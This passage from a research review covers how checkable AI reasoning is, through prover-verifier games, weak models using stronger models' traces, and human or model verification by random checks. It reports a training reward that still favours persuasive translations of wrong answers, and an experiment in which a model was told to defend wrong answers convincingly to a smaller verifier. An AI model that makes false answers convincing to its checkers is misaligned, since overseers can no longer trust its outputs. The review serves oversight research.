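| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to Kirchner and colleagues' method | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The 22.3% comes from Kim and Lee's own run with a small open model, where the tax was far larger than in the original experiment. They suggest the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

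Keeping the solver's accuracy doesn't show that the translations are legible. Kim and Lee found them shorter and better structured in later rounds but didn't test them on people. The solver is also wrong 43% of the time, and when it is, a faithful translator has to present the wrong answer. In the version of the game for which they prove an equilibrium theorem, the translator gets a higher reward for making even these answers convincing, so any protection against them has to come from the verifier.

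Kim and Lee's training reward only partly corrects this. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses points according to how far a translation scores above the average of four attempts, but it loses a fixed 2 points for a translation that scores below the average. With the scaling they describe, none of the four can score as much as 2 points above the average. A more convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore still loses fewer points than a below-average one.

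### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning

Most reasoning models are not trained with such a game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how useful these models' ordinary reasoning is to weaker models. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of each trace, from the first few percent to the whole, and asked for an answer each time. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all these portions.

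Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest for transfer utility, but the published ranks are weak evidence of a general trade-off. Across the 12 models, the ranks for accuracy and transfer utility have a correlation of only about −0.17, although the paper's own estimate is −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B fits the conclusion, since it ranked first for accuracy (81%) and eleventh for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, each about 70% accurate, ranked first and third for transfer utility.

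Roytburg and colleagues calculated transfer utility from traces that led to right answers, so it covers only half of legibility. A model whose correct traces lead a weak model to the right answer could also write incorrect traces that are just as easy to follow. For this reason, they also had weak models judge whether whole traces were correct, including some in which another model had inserted an error.

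On mathematics, weak models raised fewer false alarms and caught more errors when they judged traces from models with high transfer utility. On the logic questions, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught, so completeness improved but soundness did not. On the science questions, which can depend on chemistry facts that a small model doesn't know and can't recheck as it would a line of algebra, the benefit disappeared after the researchers controlled for trace length.

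Inserted errors were also easier to catch than the errors some models made themselves. For GPT-OSS-120B, one weak judge's F1 score for spotting wrong traces was 0.83 with inserted errors and 0.47 with natural ones. However, the natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed.

Scores from two reward models trained on preferences were almost unrelated to transfer utility once the comparison included only problems that every model had solved. Training on such scores would therefore probably not make reasoning easier to follow as a side effect.

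### Depending on known answers

Kirchner and colleagues needed the correct answer to every training problem, both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions fitted each role. Kim and Lee also needed correct answers. Debate training can work without them. A developer who already has the answers has little need for someone to check them, so legibility training is useful mainly if models also write legible solutions to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues tested on new problems from one mathematics dataset. They expect training on more varied subjects to help, but they didn't try it.

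It is equally uncertain whether solutions that are easy for small models to check are also easy for people to check. Kim and Lee tested only models, as did Roytburg and colleagues, so the evidence that people benefit comes from one project on school arithmetic. A short solution with one sum per line suits both a small model and a hurried person. In a field such as law, small models and people may need different things, and nobody knows what size of verifier best stands in for a person.

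*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can verify a model's claim without an answer key or access to the model's internals. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions, and draws one at random. The model points to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If the schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, each draw has at least a 1 in J chance of finding a conflict, however well the model argues.

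People also make mistakes when they check. If a correct check would pass a false claim with probability at most q, and the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c, then the claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser can multiply the limits for successive checks and accept the schedule once the product falls below a chosen level, such as 5%. Explanations that only clarify something don't change the product, but they may suggest where to look next.

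Whether this is practical depends on the task. With 100 requirements and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, getting the chance of accepting a wrong answer below 5% takes 332 checks, enough to go through the whole list three times. The method is much better suited to checking the product of two large tables of numbers, where a quick random test exposes a wrong result at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such tests leave at most about a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 91% chance of accepting a right one. Multiplying the tables by hand is an exact check in principle, but slips leave up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. The figures for human slips are assumptions, since no people took part.

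Each extra check also adds a chance that a true claim will fail because the model responds poorly or the person makes a mistake. Making each check easier may therefore help more than adding checks.

None of these guarantees applies when two language models simply question each other. A verifier model may miss a real flaw or object to a sound step, as Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. In their procedure, a prover splits its argument into a few claims and the verifier challenges the weakest. The table shows how often the verifier accepted an answer that the prover never changed, on graduate-level science questions and harder ones from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

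| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Science | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | Science | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% |

Haiku 4.5 distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the science questions but not on the harder ones, although the prover and its argument format were the same. The format's legibility depended on the verifier's knowledge.

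Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these, or 9.1% when the prover's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should be convincing. It accepted more of the prover's own mistakes (14.9%), but there were only 47 of those, probably on harder questions, so the difference may not be real. If it is, testing a verifier only against deliberate deception would overstate how well it catches honest errors.
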